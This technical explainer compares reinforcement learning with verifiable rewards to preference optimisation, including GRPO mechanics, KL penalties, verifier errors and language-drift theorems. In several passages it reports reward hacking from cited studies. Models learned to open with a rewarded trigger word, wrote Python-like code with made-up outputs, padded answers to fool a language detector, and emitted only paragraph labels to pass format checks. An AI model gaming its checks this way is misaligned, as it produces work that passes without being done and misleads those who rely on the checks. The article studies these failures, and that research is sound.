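# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: what it does to open-ended text, compared with preference optimisation

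## What verifiable rewards and preference optimisation each reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models on tasks with results that a program can check, such as solving an equation with one solution, writing a function that must pass its tests, or following an instruction to write exactly three paragraphs. The model attempts a task, the program checks the attempt, and training makes the attempts that pass more probable. Preference optimisation, the older approach, trains the model towards answers that people prefer, or that another model standing in for them prefers. Developers often apply both to one model, which then also answers requests for stories, advice and conversation that no program checked during training. Whether RLVR changes this open-ended text, and how its effects compare with those of preference optimisation, depends first on what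 each method rewards.

### Language models and imitation

Given a prompt and the response so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). A sampling procedure draws one token, appends it and repeats. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes this in reinforcement learning terms: the state is the prompt plus the partial response, the action is the next token, and one finished response is an episode. Multiplying the token probabilities together gives the probability of the whole response, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ from a model with parameters $\theta$. Every method below adjusts $\theta$ to make some responses more probable, which makes others less probable because the probabilities sum to one.

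Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which is good at continuing documents but unreliable at answering requests. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses written by people or other models. Training raises the probability of each token in an example given the tokens before it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, for which the company hired about 40 contractors. The resulting demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts. SFT involves no reward. It treats every token of a demonstration as a target, including phrasing and punctuation, and does not distinguish an example's merits from its flaws.

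### Preference optimisation

Comparing two answers is often easier than writing a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exploits this in two steps, the first of which turns comparisons into a score. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded a set of pairs with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. OpenAI then trained a reward model on the pairs: a language model with its output layer changed so that it takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, $r_\phi(x, y)$. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to choices:

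$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training the reward model finds the $\phi$ that makes the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. The score therefore estimates what those labellers would choose, and its zero point is arbitrary.

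In the second step the language model writes responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r_\phi(x, y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

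The first term is the average score of the model's own responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT model it started from. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses written by the model in training, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose training has made each of the 200 tokens in a response 10% more probable than it was under the reference model. The logarithm of the ratio is then about 19, and at $\beta = 0.05$, the value in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the penalty subtracts almost one point from that response's reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training comparisons, and without the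 penalty the model being trained could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

The same paper introduced a second form of preference optimisation, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples during training. Its starting point is that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The best possible model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divides by a normalising constant $Z(x)$. Turned round, the same equation expresses the reward through the model:

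$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too many to add up. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from a file of preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

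The first logarithm measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the reference model, and the second does the same for the rejected response. Their difference, scaled by $\beta$, serves as the reward gap. The function $\sigma$ converts this gap into a predicted probability that the preferred response wins, and the negative logarithm makes the loss larger when that probability is low. At the start of a run the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the prediction for every pair is 50%. Each update then raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with the largest steps on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

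The preferences in either form need not come from people. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4o rate each response in their preference data from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the response with the highest average as the preferred one and drew the rejected one from those with lower averages. A model used this way is called an LLM judge, and its ratings are still opinions about the quality of a complete response.

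### Verifiable rewards

The name RLVR comes from the same paper, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024. Lambert and colleagues define the method by a single substitution. They keep the RLHF objective, KL penalty included, and put a verification function $v$ where the reward model stood:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, v(x, y) \,\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

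They set $\alpha$ to 10 after pilot runs and did not tune it further. A reward can be verifiable without a KL term in the objective. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the general objective as just the expected value of $r(o, a)$, a reward that a rule computes from an output $o$ and a reference answer $a$. The algorithm used to maximise it can also vary; PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) are the common choices.

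The program that supplies $v$ is called the verifier. The most common kind checks the model's final answer. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the Tülu 3 verifier extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the stored solution. For code, the verifier runs unit tests. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, ran the model's solutions to competition problems against predefined test cases, while the Tülu 3 team left code execution to later work. A format rule needs no reference answer. About half of the roughly 30,000 prompts in the Tülu 3 run included a constraint, such as a required number of paragraphs, and a small function for each type of constraint tested whether the response met it. DeepSeek-AI required the model to enclose its reasoning in a pair of tags and gave the reward for doing so the same weight as the one for accuracy.

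Learning from checked answers predates RLVR. Lambert and colleagues present RLVR as a simpler form of methods that bootstrapped a model's reasoning from 2022 onwards and of reinforcement learning on the results of running code. They also take a signal that work from 2024 had used only for mathematics and extend it to instruction following. Some of the literature prefers the term "rule-based rewards", which the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) treats as equivalent. The term is a little loose, because the verifier is sometimes itself a trained model. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) mentions several projects that train a language model to decide whether a response is equivalent to the reference answer, which helps when "one half" and "0.5" should both count. Such a model can make mistakes that string matching cannot, but its reward still counts as verifiable because its task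 is to recognise a known answer, not to estimate which answer people would like better.

### Which words each reward depends on

Models trained with RLVR usually write at length before they answer. In *Language Models That Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) divide this output into a reasoning trace $z$ and a final answer $y$ for the user, which the model generates from the prompt and the trace. The RLVR reward is 1 if $y$ matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of $z$. In *DeepSeek-R1*, tags separate the trace from the answer. The Tülu 3 models write their working and answer as one continuous response, so the verifier has to find the answer inside it.

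Suppose a user asks how many rolls a baker has left after filling 6 trays with 14 rolls each and selling 59. A model might write in its trace that 6 times 14 is 84 and that 84 minus 59 is 35, correct the 35 to 25, and then tell the user that the baker has 25 rolls left. An answer-matching verifier extracts "25", matches it to the stored answer and gives the full reward. The reward would be the same if the trace changed language halfway through, if two errors in the working cancelled out, or if the sentence around the number were rude. A response with flawless working but a wrong last digit in the final answer would get no reward.

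*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives "Write a story about a wise frog" as a typical request. No stored story exists that a correct response must match, so answer matching cannot score the responses. If the user adds "in exactly three paragraphs", a format rule can count the paragraph breaks, but three paragraphs on any subject would pass. A reward model scores the story, including its plot, tone and wording, and possibly the language model's planning notes.

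| Reward | Arithmetic prompt | Story prompt, with "in exactly three paragraphs" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer match | The number 25 | Nothing, for lack of a reference answer |
| Format rule from the prompt | Nothing, since the prompt sets no format | The paragraph breaks |
| Reward model on the final answer | The sentence to the user | The whole story, without the planning notes |
| Reward model on the whole output | The working and the sentence | The planning notes and the story |

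The KL penalty covers more of the output than any verifier in the table. It penalises changes from the reference model's probabilities at every token, so in RLVR runs that keep it, it is the only part of the objective that depends on the wording of the trace. However, it applies only on training prompts.

RLVR and RLHF usually differ both in the source of the reward and in how much of the text it covers. The table therefore contrasts a program that checks a few characters with a learned model that scores the whole text. But a developer can change either feature without the other, and the training of DeepSeek-R1 included most of the combinations. Its helpfulness reward came from a reward model that scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. Its safety reward also came from a trained model, but covered the entire output, including the reasoning trace.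 To discourage mixed languages, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the trace that belonged to the target language. A program can compute this reward by counting words in the trace, which an answer match ignores. Bhaskar and colleagues likewise have the model write a long trace, as in RLVR, and then use a preference-trained reward model to score only the final answer.

A difference between an RLVR model and an RLHF model could therefore come from the verifier, from the narrowness of what it checked, or from both. It could also come from the prompts. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where and What to Reward?* that RLVR usually trains on problems with known answers and RLHF on conversation, so an ordinary comparison of the two changes the prompts as well as the reward.

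### Why open-ended requests have no ordinary verifier

Open-ended generation means producing text for requests that have many acceptable responses and no single correct one, such as stories, advice, summaries and most chat. A verifier needs a test that good responses pass and bad ones fail. For the baker's rolls, the test is comparing the answer with one number. But thousands of very different frog stories would please a reader, and no stored text or short rule separates them from the dull ones. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) describes the true objective in creative writing or summarisation as a hidden quality function $Q(x, y)$ that nobody has a program to compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules to score mathematics and code wherever rules would work, and a reward model for questions with no definitive ground truth, such as creative writing.

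Open-ended requests are hard to score because they have many good answers and because, as *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) stresses, success comes in degrees and in several respects. A summary can be accurate but unreadable, or fluent but missing the main point, and a single pass-or-fail score would treat these failures alike. The subject of a request does not determine whether it is open-ended. In mathematics, "solve this equation" has a checkable answer, while "explain to a ten-year-old why we may not divide by zero" has many good ones.

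Parts of an open-ended request may still be checkable, as the paragraph count was, and developers have tried to extend program-like checks further. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubric rewards, in which a judge model checks a response against a list of written criteria, one by one. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* mentions a cruder method, which rewards a response for its BLEU score against a reference text. BLEU comes from machine translation and measures overlapping word sequences. A program can compute the score for a frog story instantly, but the score measures resemblance to the reference story, so an excellent story with a different plot would score very low.

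## Setting up a training run: the choices that affect text outside the target tasks

An RLVR run doesn't reward stories, but it changes the parameters the model uses to write them. Developers choose the run's settings mainly to raise accuracy on the checked tasks. These settings also influence how far the model moves from its starting point and which habits of wording it acquires. Most of the experiments below measured benchmark scores, not stories or conversation, so for several settings the effect on open-ended text is an inference from how the algorithm works.

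### The starting checkpoint

A developer can start from a base model (an RL-Zero run), from a model after SFT, or from one that has also gone through DPO. Starting from a base model shows the reward's effect most clearly, because the model hasn't first been trained on demonstrations or preferences. But a mathematics verifier doesn't directly train it to converse. A model that has completed SFT and DPO already converses well, which makes it more useful after the run, but it also has more conversational ability that the run could weaken.

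In 2024, Lambert and colleagues compared two starting points for Tülu 3, an SFT checkpoint and a DPO checkpoint trained from it. Both reached the same level of reward on GSM8K, but at the same KL coefficient the SFT checkpoint moved further from its own starting distribution. The team attributed this to its being worse at the task to begin with. The stronger starting point usually scored better on test questions too. If distance from the start is a rough guide to side effects, a model that can already do most of the task is the safer choice.

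A KL penalty towards the starting checkpoint preserves whatever that checkpoint does, including the rambling of a base model or the stock phrases of a DPO model.

### Prompts and verifier

Responses to narrow prompt sets are easy to check, and training on them produces targeted gains. The Tülu 3 run used prompts with format constraints, along with about 7,500 prompts each from GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. In separate ablations, training on any one of these prompt types raised the test score for that type but did not always raise the average across all evaluations. When a run uses only mathematics prompts, no term in the objective acts directly on conversational prompts, so nothing in it opposes changes in the model's responses to them. Prompts with format constraints are closer to open-ended writing, but the verifier does not check most of the text in each response.

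The verifier can also be wrong. A false positive rewards an incorrect response, as when a program with a bug passes tests that never trigger the bug. A false negative withholds the reward from a correct response, often because the answer has an unexpected format. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. Rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones. Unit tests tend to err by accepting incorrect programs, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that recent pipelines still use the fraction of tests passed as a reward with no check that the tests are adequate. One language model used to verify competition mathematics had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%.

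Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. A wrong answer then earns 0.1 on average and a correct one 0.8, which leaves 0.7 of the original difference between them. In general, the remaining difference is

$$J = 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}$$

where FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), errors mostly slow the learning while $J$ is positive, whereas at zero or below, further training stagnates or makes the model worse. At equal $J$, false positives often do more damage than false negatives.

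This analysis treats errors as random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied errors that depend on the wording of the response. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, changing one thing at a time in an otherwise perfect verifier. When the verifier rewarded every response containing "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word. Their arithmetic remained mostly correct, but accuracy stalled below that of a run with the unaltered verifier. When the rewarded word was "python", the models wrote Python-like code followed by a made-up output. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 85.6% with the unaltered verifier, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

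False negatives from the verifier can also change a model's language. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues made the verifier reject all answers in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Someone who saw only the outputs might have attributed the Chinese to the pretraining data.

Egashira and colleagues measured these effects on the arithmetic task itself. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics, once with clean rewards and once with deliberately corrupted rewards, then tested the models on four benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. Their standard setting for the corrupted rewards used the 10% and 20% error rates of the example above.

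| Accuracy (%) | Before RLVR | Clean rewards | Corrupted rewards | Corrupted rewards, corrected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.7 | 61.1 | 50.0 | 61.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 73.9 | 73.9 | 43.9 | 74.2 |
| HellaSwag | 55.0 | 55.9 | 33.9 | 56.1 |
| GPQA | 28.4 | 29.1 | 19.4 | 29.2 |

General scores did not fall when the rewards were clean, so training on mathematics alone did not cause the loss. The evidence covers one small model, and none of the four benchmarks measures prose quality, but drops this large are a strong reason to audit the verifier before blaming RLVR itself.

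The corrected update in the last column reweights each response using the false-negative rate. In a live run, a small language model can estimate this rate by rechecking a sample of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has tested the correction against false positives that a model can learn to trigger. Egashira and colleagues tried to address those by using the perfect verifier at intervals. Using it on every tenth step mostly repaired the stalled runs, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the models kept the trigger words alongside correct reasoning, so accuracy can recover while a learned habit of wording remains.

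### Samples per prompt and the GRPO update

GRPO draws a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and scores each one against the others. The result is the response's advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model answers the question about the baker's rolls eight times. Two responses end in 25 and earn a reward of 1; the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25. The population standard deviation, which *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) uses in its definition, is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct response therefore has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The eight advantages add up to zero.

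The update then raises or lowers the probability of every token according to the advantage of the response that contains it. With the KL penalty included, the objective for one prompt is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

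Here $|y_i|$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of token $t$ divided by its probability when the model sampled the response. The advantage has no index $t$ because it is the same at every position in a response, as *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) makes explicit.

Suppose one of the two correct responses opens with "Certainly! Let us count the rolls." Each of those tokens receives +1.73, the same as the "25". If a wrong response multiplies 6 by 14 correctly but then makes a mistake in the subtraction, the multiplication tokens still receive −0.58, because GRPO uses no information about which words produced the right answer.

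Comparing responses within the group removes some of this accidental credit. If the same opening appears in one of the two correct responses and three of the six wrong ones, its advantages add up to $1.73 - 3 \times 0.58$, which is zero apart from rounding. If it appears in both correct responses and three wrong ones, they add up to +1.73. With only two correct responses, chance overlaps like this are common. Their effects tend to cancel over many prompts, but wording that regularly accompanies correct answers keeps gaining probability.

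Egashira and colleagues used a similar quantity to explain why rewarding different trigger words led to different results. They computed advantages with the perfect verifier and averaged them over all responses that contained a given phrase. Accuracy collapsed when they rewarded a phrase that was common at the start and tended to occur in wrong answers, but it tended to plateau when they rewarded a common phrase that accompanied correct answers.

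If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The verifier then contributes nothing to the update, however much the responses differ in tone or clarity. If the objective includes a KL penalty, the penalty still pulls the model back towards the reference. Gupta and Joshi describe how DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, filters out such groups.

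With larger groups, it is less common for every sample to receive the same reward. For a prompt that the model solves a quarter of the time, this happens in 32% of cases with four samples, 10% with eight and 1% with sixteen. For a prompt that it solves one time in twenty, the figures are 81%, 66% and 44%. More samples also give a better estimate of whether an opening phrase is associated with success or only coincided with it by chance, but they require more generation per update.

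The other parts of the update rule also affect ungraded text. Dividing by $|y_i|$ spreads the advantage over the whole response, so each token in a wrong 1,000-token response receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in a wrong 100-token response. Dr. GRPO, another variant in Gupta and Joshi's review, drops both this division and the division by the standard deviation. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token equal weight.

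Clipping limits the size of a single step. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once the probability of a token in a correct response has risen by 20% since sampling, the objective no longer rewards raising it further. But each new batch is sampled from the updated model, which resets the baseline for that 20%, so many small steps can still add up to a large change. Only the KL penalty compares the model with a fixed starting point.

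PPO, which Lambert and colleagues used for Tülu 3, replaces the group average with a value model, a second network that predicts the eventual reward from a partial response. The value model can assign different advantages to different tokens, but it needs its own memory and training. The team got their best GSM8K scores, and higher averages elsewhere, when they initialised the value model from a reward model they had trained on preferences.

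### The KL penalty

Lambert and colleagues tested KL coefficients from 0.1 down to 0.01 on each type of prompt, and as low as 0.001 on GSM8K. Smaller coefficients let the model move further from its starting point, and the average score across their evaluations usually fell as that distance grew, though in one comparison the highest average came at the greatest distance. On GSM8K and MATH, smaller coefficients did not reliably produce higher training rewards. They used a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.05$ for the final 8-billion-parameter model.

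Over-optimisation was plainest with format constraints. At $\beta = 0.01$, the model optimised for the checks so heavily that its responses no longer had meaningful content. At $\beta = 0.1$, most of the published examples were sensible. When asked for the length of a pen without using three rare words, the model answered 14 to 15.5 cm. But when asked for the length in five paragraphs separated by dividers, it wrote only the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5".

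Despite this history, several later RLVR papers omit the KL penalty. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) sets $\beta$ to zero "for simplicity in optimization" and cites three other papers from 2025 that do the same. The objective in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* has no KL term. Omitting the penalty also saves the computation and memory needed to run the reference model.

Another argument for dropping the KL penalty is that it can limit accuracy. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, then under the exact solution of the RLHF objective, a reference model that is right 25% of the time could improve to only 48% at $\beta = 1$, but to over 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$. In theory, then, the limit matters little at the usual small coefficients, although the penalty can still slow a run of limited length. Published values of $\beta$ are comparable only between runs that scale their rewards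 in the same way. Verifier errors strengthen the case for dropping the penalty. Gupta and Joshi found in their review that random errors that would otherwise only delay training can lower the final accuracy when a KL penalty is present.

Other recent work keeps the penalty. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) includes it to limit drift and to steady training on the small datasets typical of verifiable tasks. In *GUI-Libra* (2026), which concerns agents that operate graphical interfaces, models trained without the penalty got worse on evaluation while their training reward kept rising, and their outputs became much less varied. A small penalty stabilised both evaluation performance and output variety. *Rate or Fate?* also recommends the penalty for stability, but warns that it cannot make a misleading verifier useful.

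A KL penalty gives only limited protection against drift from the reference model. *ARMOR* (2026) continued training models into the phase where over-optimisation appears. Without a penalty, validation performance fell immediately, and adding one brought a trade-off. The usual penalty is averaged over the trained model's own responses, so it increases little when the model stops writing some kinds of response. If the reference model divides its probability equally among ten ways of solving a problem and the trained model keeps only one, the divergence is $\log 10$, about 2.3. At $\beta = 0.05$, this lowers the reward by only 0.12, which a modest gain in accuracy can outweigh. Raising $\beta$ to 1.0 penalises every departure from the reference more heavily, including the useful ones.

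*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a penalty that covers only the verified-correct responses. The model can freely shift probability from wrong answers to right ones, but it is penalised for changing the relative probabilities of the right ones. In experiments that trained a model on one task after another, the penalty gave a favourable balance between keeping old abilities and learning new ones. It needs a verifier to identify the correct responses, so it cannot directly protect the model's behaviour in conversation.

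A small penalty is the more cautious default for a developer who cares about open-ended text. But the evidence for it comes mostly from benchmark scores, and *ARMOR* gives reason to doubt that the penalty preserves variety.

### Temperature, length limit and stopping point

The sampling temperature controls how often the model tries unlikely tokens during training. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values favour the most likely tokens, and higher values make the probabilities more even. Suppose an English word has a probability of 90% at some point in the trace and a Chinese word has 1%. The model is 90 times as likely to sample the English word as the Chinese one at a temperature of 1, compared with 8,100 times at 0.5 and just over 42 times at 1.2.

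A low sampling temperature keeps the text conventional but makes the eight responses more alike, so more groups are all correct or all incorrect. Raising the temperature produces more varied solutions, but also more oddities in responses that turn out to be correct, and those oddities then receive a positive advantage. Lambert and colleagues and Egashira and colleagues both trained at a temperature of 1.0.

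The limit on response length effectively becomes part of the reward. A response cut off before it states its answer usually counts as wrong, and every token in it, including any sound reasoning, receives a negative advantage. The Tülu 3 team allowed up to 2,048 tokens and applied a penalty of 10 to unfinished responses, which favours responses that end properly and can also favour short ones. A generous limit risks the opposite. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* observes that GRPO with an outcome-only reward tends to produce overthinking. Developers can also exclude truncated responses from the update. According to Gupta and Joshi, this helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

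The last choice is when to stop. Longer training may solve more of the checked problems, but it also gives the model more time to drift and find errors in the verifier. The training reward is a poor guide to when to stop, as the *GUI-Libra* runs illustrate. Lambert and colleagues examined checkpoints every 40 to 100 steps, chose the one with the best development scores and released models from before the end of their runs. Their development suite included a chat benchmark, AlpacaEval, as well as mathematics. If they had tested only mathematics, they could have chosen a checkpoint that had already become worse at conversation.

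## Why rewarding checked answers can change ungraded text

RLVR can change text that nobody graded, both in the response that earned the reward and in responses to unrelated prompts. How much the text changes, and whether it becomes harder to read, depends on the model and the task.

### How an update reaches other text

The reasoning trace is the ungraded text most likely to change, because GRPO gives its tokens the same credit as the answer's tokens, while an answer-matching verifier checks only the answer.

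Responses to other prompts change because all tasks share one set of parameters. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, observed this effect within mathematics. They sampled 256 responses per question from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math before and after RLVR. Of the test questions that the model answered correctly one to four times before training, 61.1% stayed in that range, 16.7% dropped to zero and the rest improved. During training, all eight samples for such a hard question are usually wrong, so usually only easier questions determine how the shared parameters change. Requests for stories never appear in a mathematics run, so they have just as little influence on those changes.

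Training also concentrates probability on responses that already succeed. In a toy model, each complete response has one adjustable score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the average reward $J$ with respect to the score of response $i$ is $p_i(r_i - J)$, where $p_i$ is the response's probability and $r_i$ is its reward, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the model gives a correct solution in plain sentences 20% of the time, the same solution in clipped notes 5% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise, then $J$ is 0.25 and the gradients for the two correct solutions are 0.15 and 0.0375. The plain sentences therefore gain faster, and their 4-to-1 lead over the notes widens even though the verifier rewards both equally. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same feedback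 in full-size runs, where the model samples its more probable correct responses more often and so training reinforces them more often. This process favours wording that was common at the start, which will usually be ordinary.

### The argument that RLVR permits unlimited drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a formal argument that optimising a checked answer leaves the language of the trace unconstrained. They treat a model $\pi$ as a distribution over pairs of a trace $z$ and an answer $y$, and compare it with a distribution $P_{\mathrm{HL}}$ of what people would write. Language drift is the average divergence between the two:

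$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Nobody can compute $P_{\mathrm{HL}}$, but the proofs hold for any fixed distribution that gives every possible text some probability. Unlike the usual KL penalty, this divergence averages over human text, so it becomes large when the model is very unlikely to write things that people write.

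The proofs do not model any particular training algorithm. An RLVR run is any sequence of checkpoints whose expected reward $\mathcal{R}$, the probability of a correct final answer, never falls below that of the previous checkpoint. An SFT run is any sequence whose cross-entropy on the training data never rises. Sullivan and Koller then prove three theorems:

$$\text{Theorem 1:}\quad \sup\, \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n^{\mathrm{RLVR}}) = \infty$$

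$$\text{Theorem 2:}\quad \sup\, \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n^{\mathrm{SFT}}) \le \gamma < \infty$$

$$\text{Theorem 3:}\quad \text{for every } \epsilon \ge 0 \text{ there is a } \delta > \epsilon \text{ with } \max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi) \le \delta} \mathcal{R}(\pi) \;>\; \max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi) \le \epsilon} \mathcal{R}(\pi)$$

RLVR sets no upper limit on drift, but SFT does. Any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach.

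The proof of Theorem 1 constructs a model that always writes the trace people would be least likely to write, followed by the correct answer. Mixing a growing share of this model into the starting model raises the expected reward, shrinks the probability of every other trace towards zero, and makes drift grow without limit. In SFT, by contrast, the traces are part of the training target. A model that stopped producing text like the demonstrations would have a high cross-entropy, which the definition of an SFT run rules out. The bound $\gamma$ may still be very large, because it depends on the largest ratio between the probability of a text in human writing and its probability in the training data. Sullivan and Koller accept that an SFT run can drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

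### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 1 shows only that drift is possible. The run in its proof moves towards a hand-built model, and nothing in the proof suggests that GRPO would find one. The definition of an RLVR run also leaves out the KL penalty. Sullivan and Koller write that RLVR "does not in itself *cause* language drift to occur".

A model can satisfy Theorem 3 without writing a single strange sentence, even though the theorem sounds stronger. Suppose people answer a question wrongly 10% of the time, and a model writes exactly as people do except that it makes fewer mistakes. At an error rate of 1%, its drift is 0.14, and each further tenfold reduction in errors adds a little over 0.2. Drift therefore tends to infinity as the errors disappear, even though every trace is still one that a person might have written.

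Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in Theorem 3 can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model writes the usual human reasoning for a problem that most people get wrong, and then gives the correct answer, the words of the trace can no longer mean what they normally mean. But the model could also write a new, valid argument in ordinary English. This would count as drift because people rarely write that argument, even though a reader could follow it easily. The definition therefore does not distinguish unfamiliar content from unfamiliar language. Sullivan and Koller also suggest that legible reasoning must reduce performance on the hardest tasks, but the theorem does not show this, and they have not yet tested it experimentally.

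The theorems also compare RLVR with SFT, not with preference optimisation. Theorem 1 requires only that the reward ignore the trace. The reward model in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments, which scored only the final answer, meets that condition, as does DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward. With either reward, a model could write any trace before a high-scoring answer, and the same proof would apply. Whether a reward covers the trace therefore matters more here than whether it comes from a program or from preferences. The SFT bound does not carry over to DPO, because the DPO loss depends on the gap between two log-ratios. That loss can improve while the probability of the preferred response falls, as long as the probability of the rejected response falls further.

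### The experiment on three small models

To test whether drift occurs in practice, Sullivan and Koller trained three base models (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) on GSM8K. They trained each model separately with SFT on worked solutions and with DAPO, a GRPO variant, using five random seeds per method, for 30 runs in total.

Since they could not compute drift directly, they measured how well other models could follow the traces. They cut each trace to between 0% and 90% of its length and gave the fragment, without the question, to three small instruction-tuned models. Each small model had to predict the trained model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The legibility figures below summarise the area between the RLVR and SFT curves. A negative value means the small models followed the RLVR traces less well.

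| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before training, first / last answer | 6% / 2% | 2% / 1% | 41% / 20% |
| Correct after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Correct after SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility, RLVR minus SFT | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility to runs with other seeds, RLVR minus SFT | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

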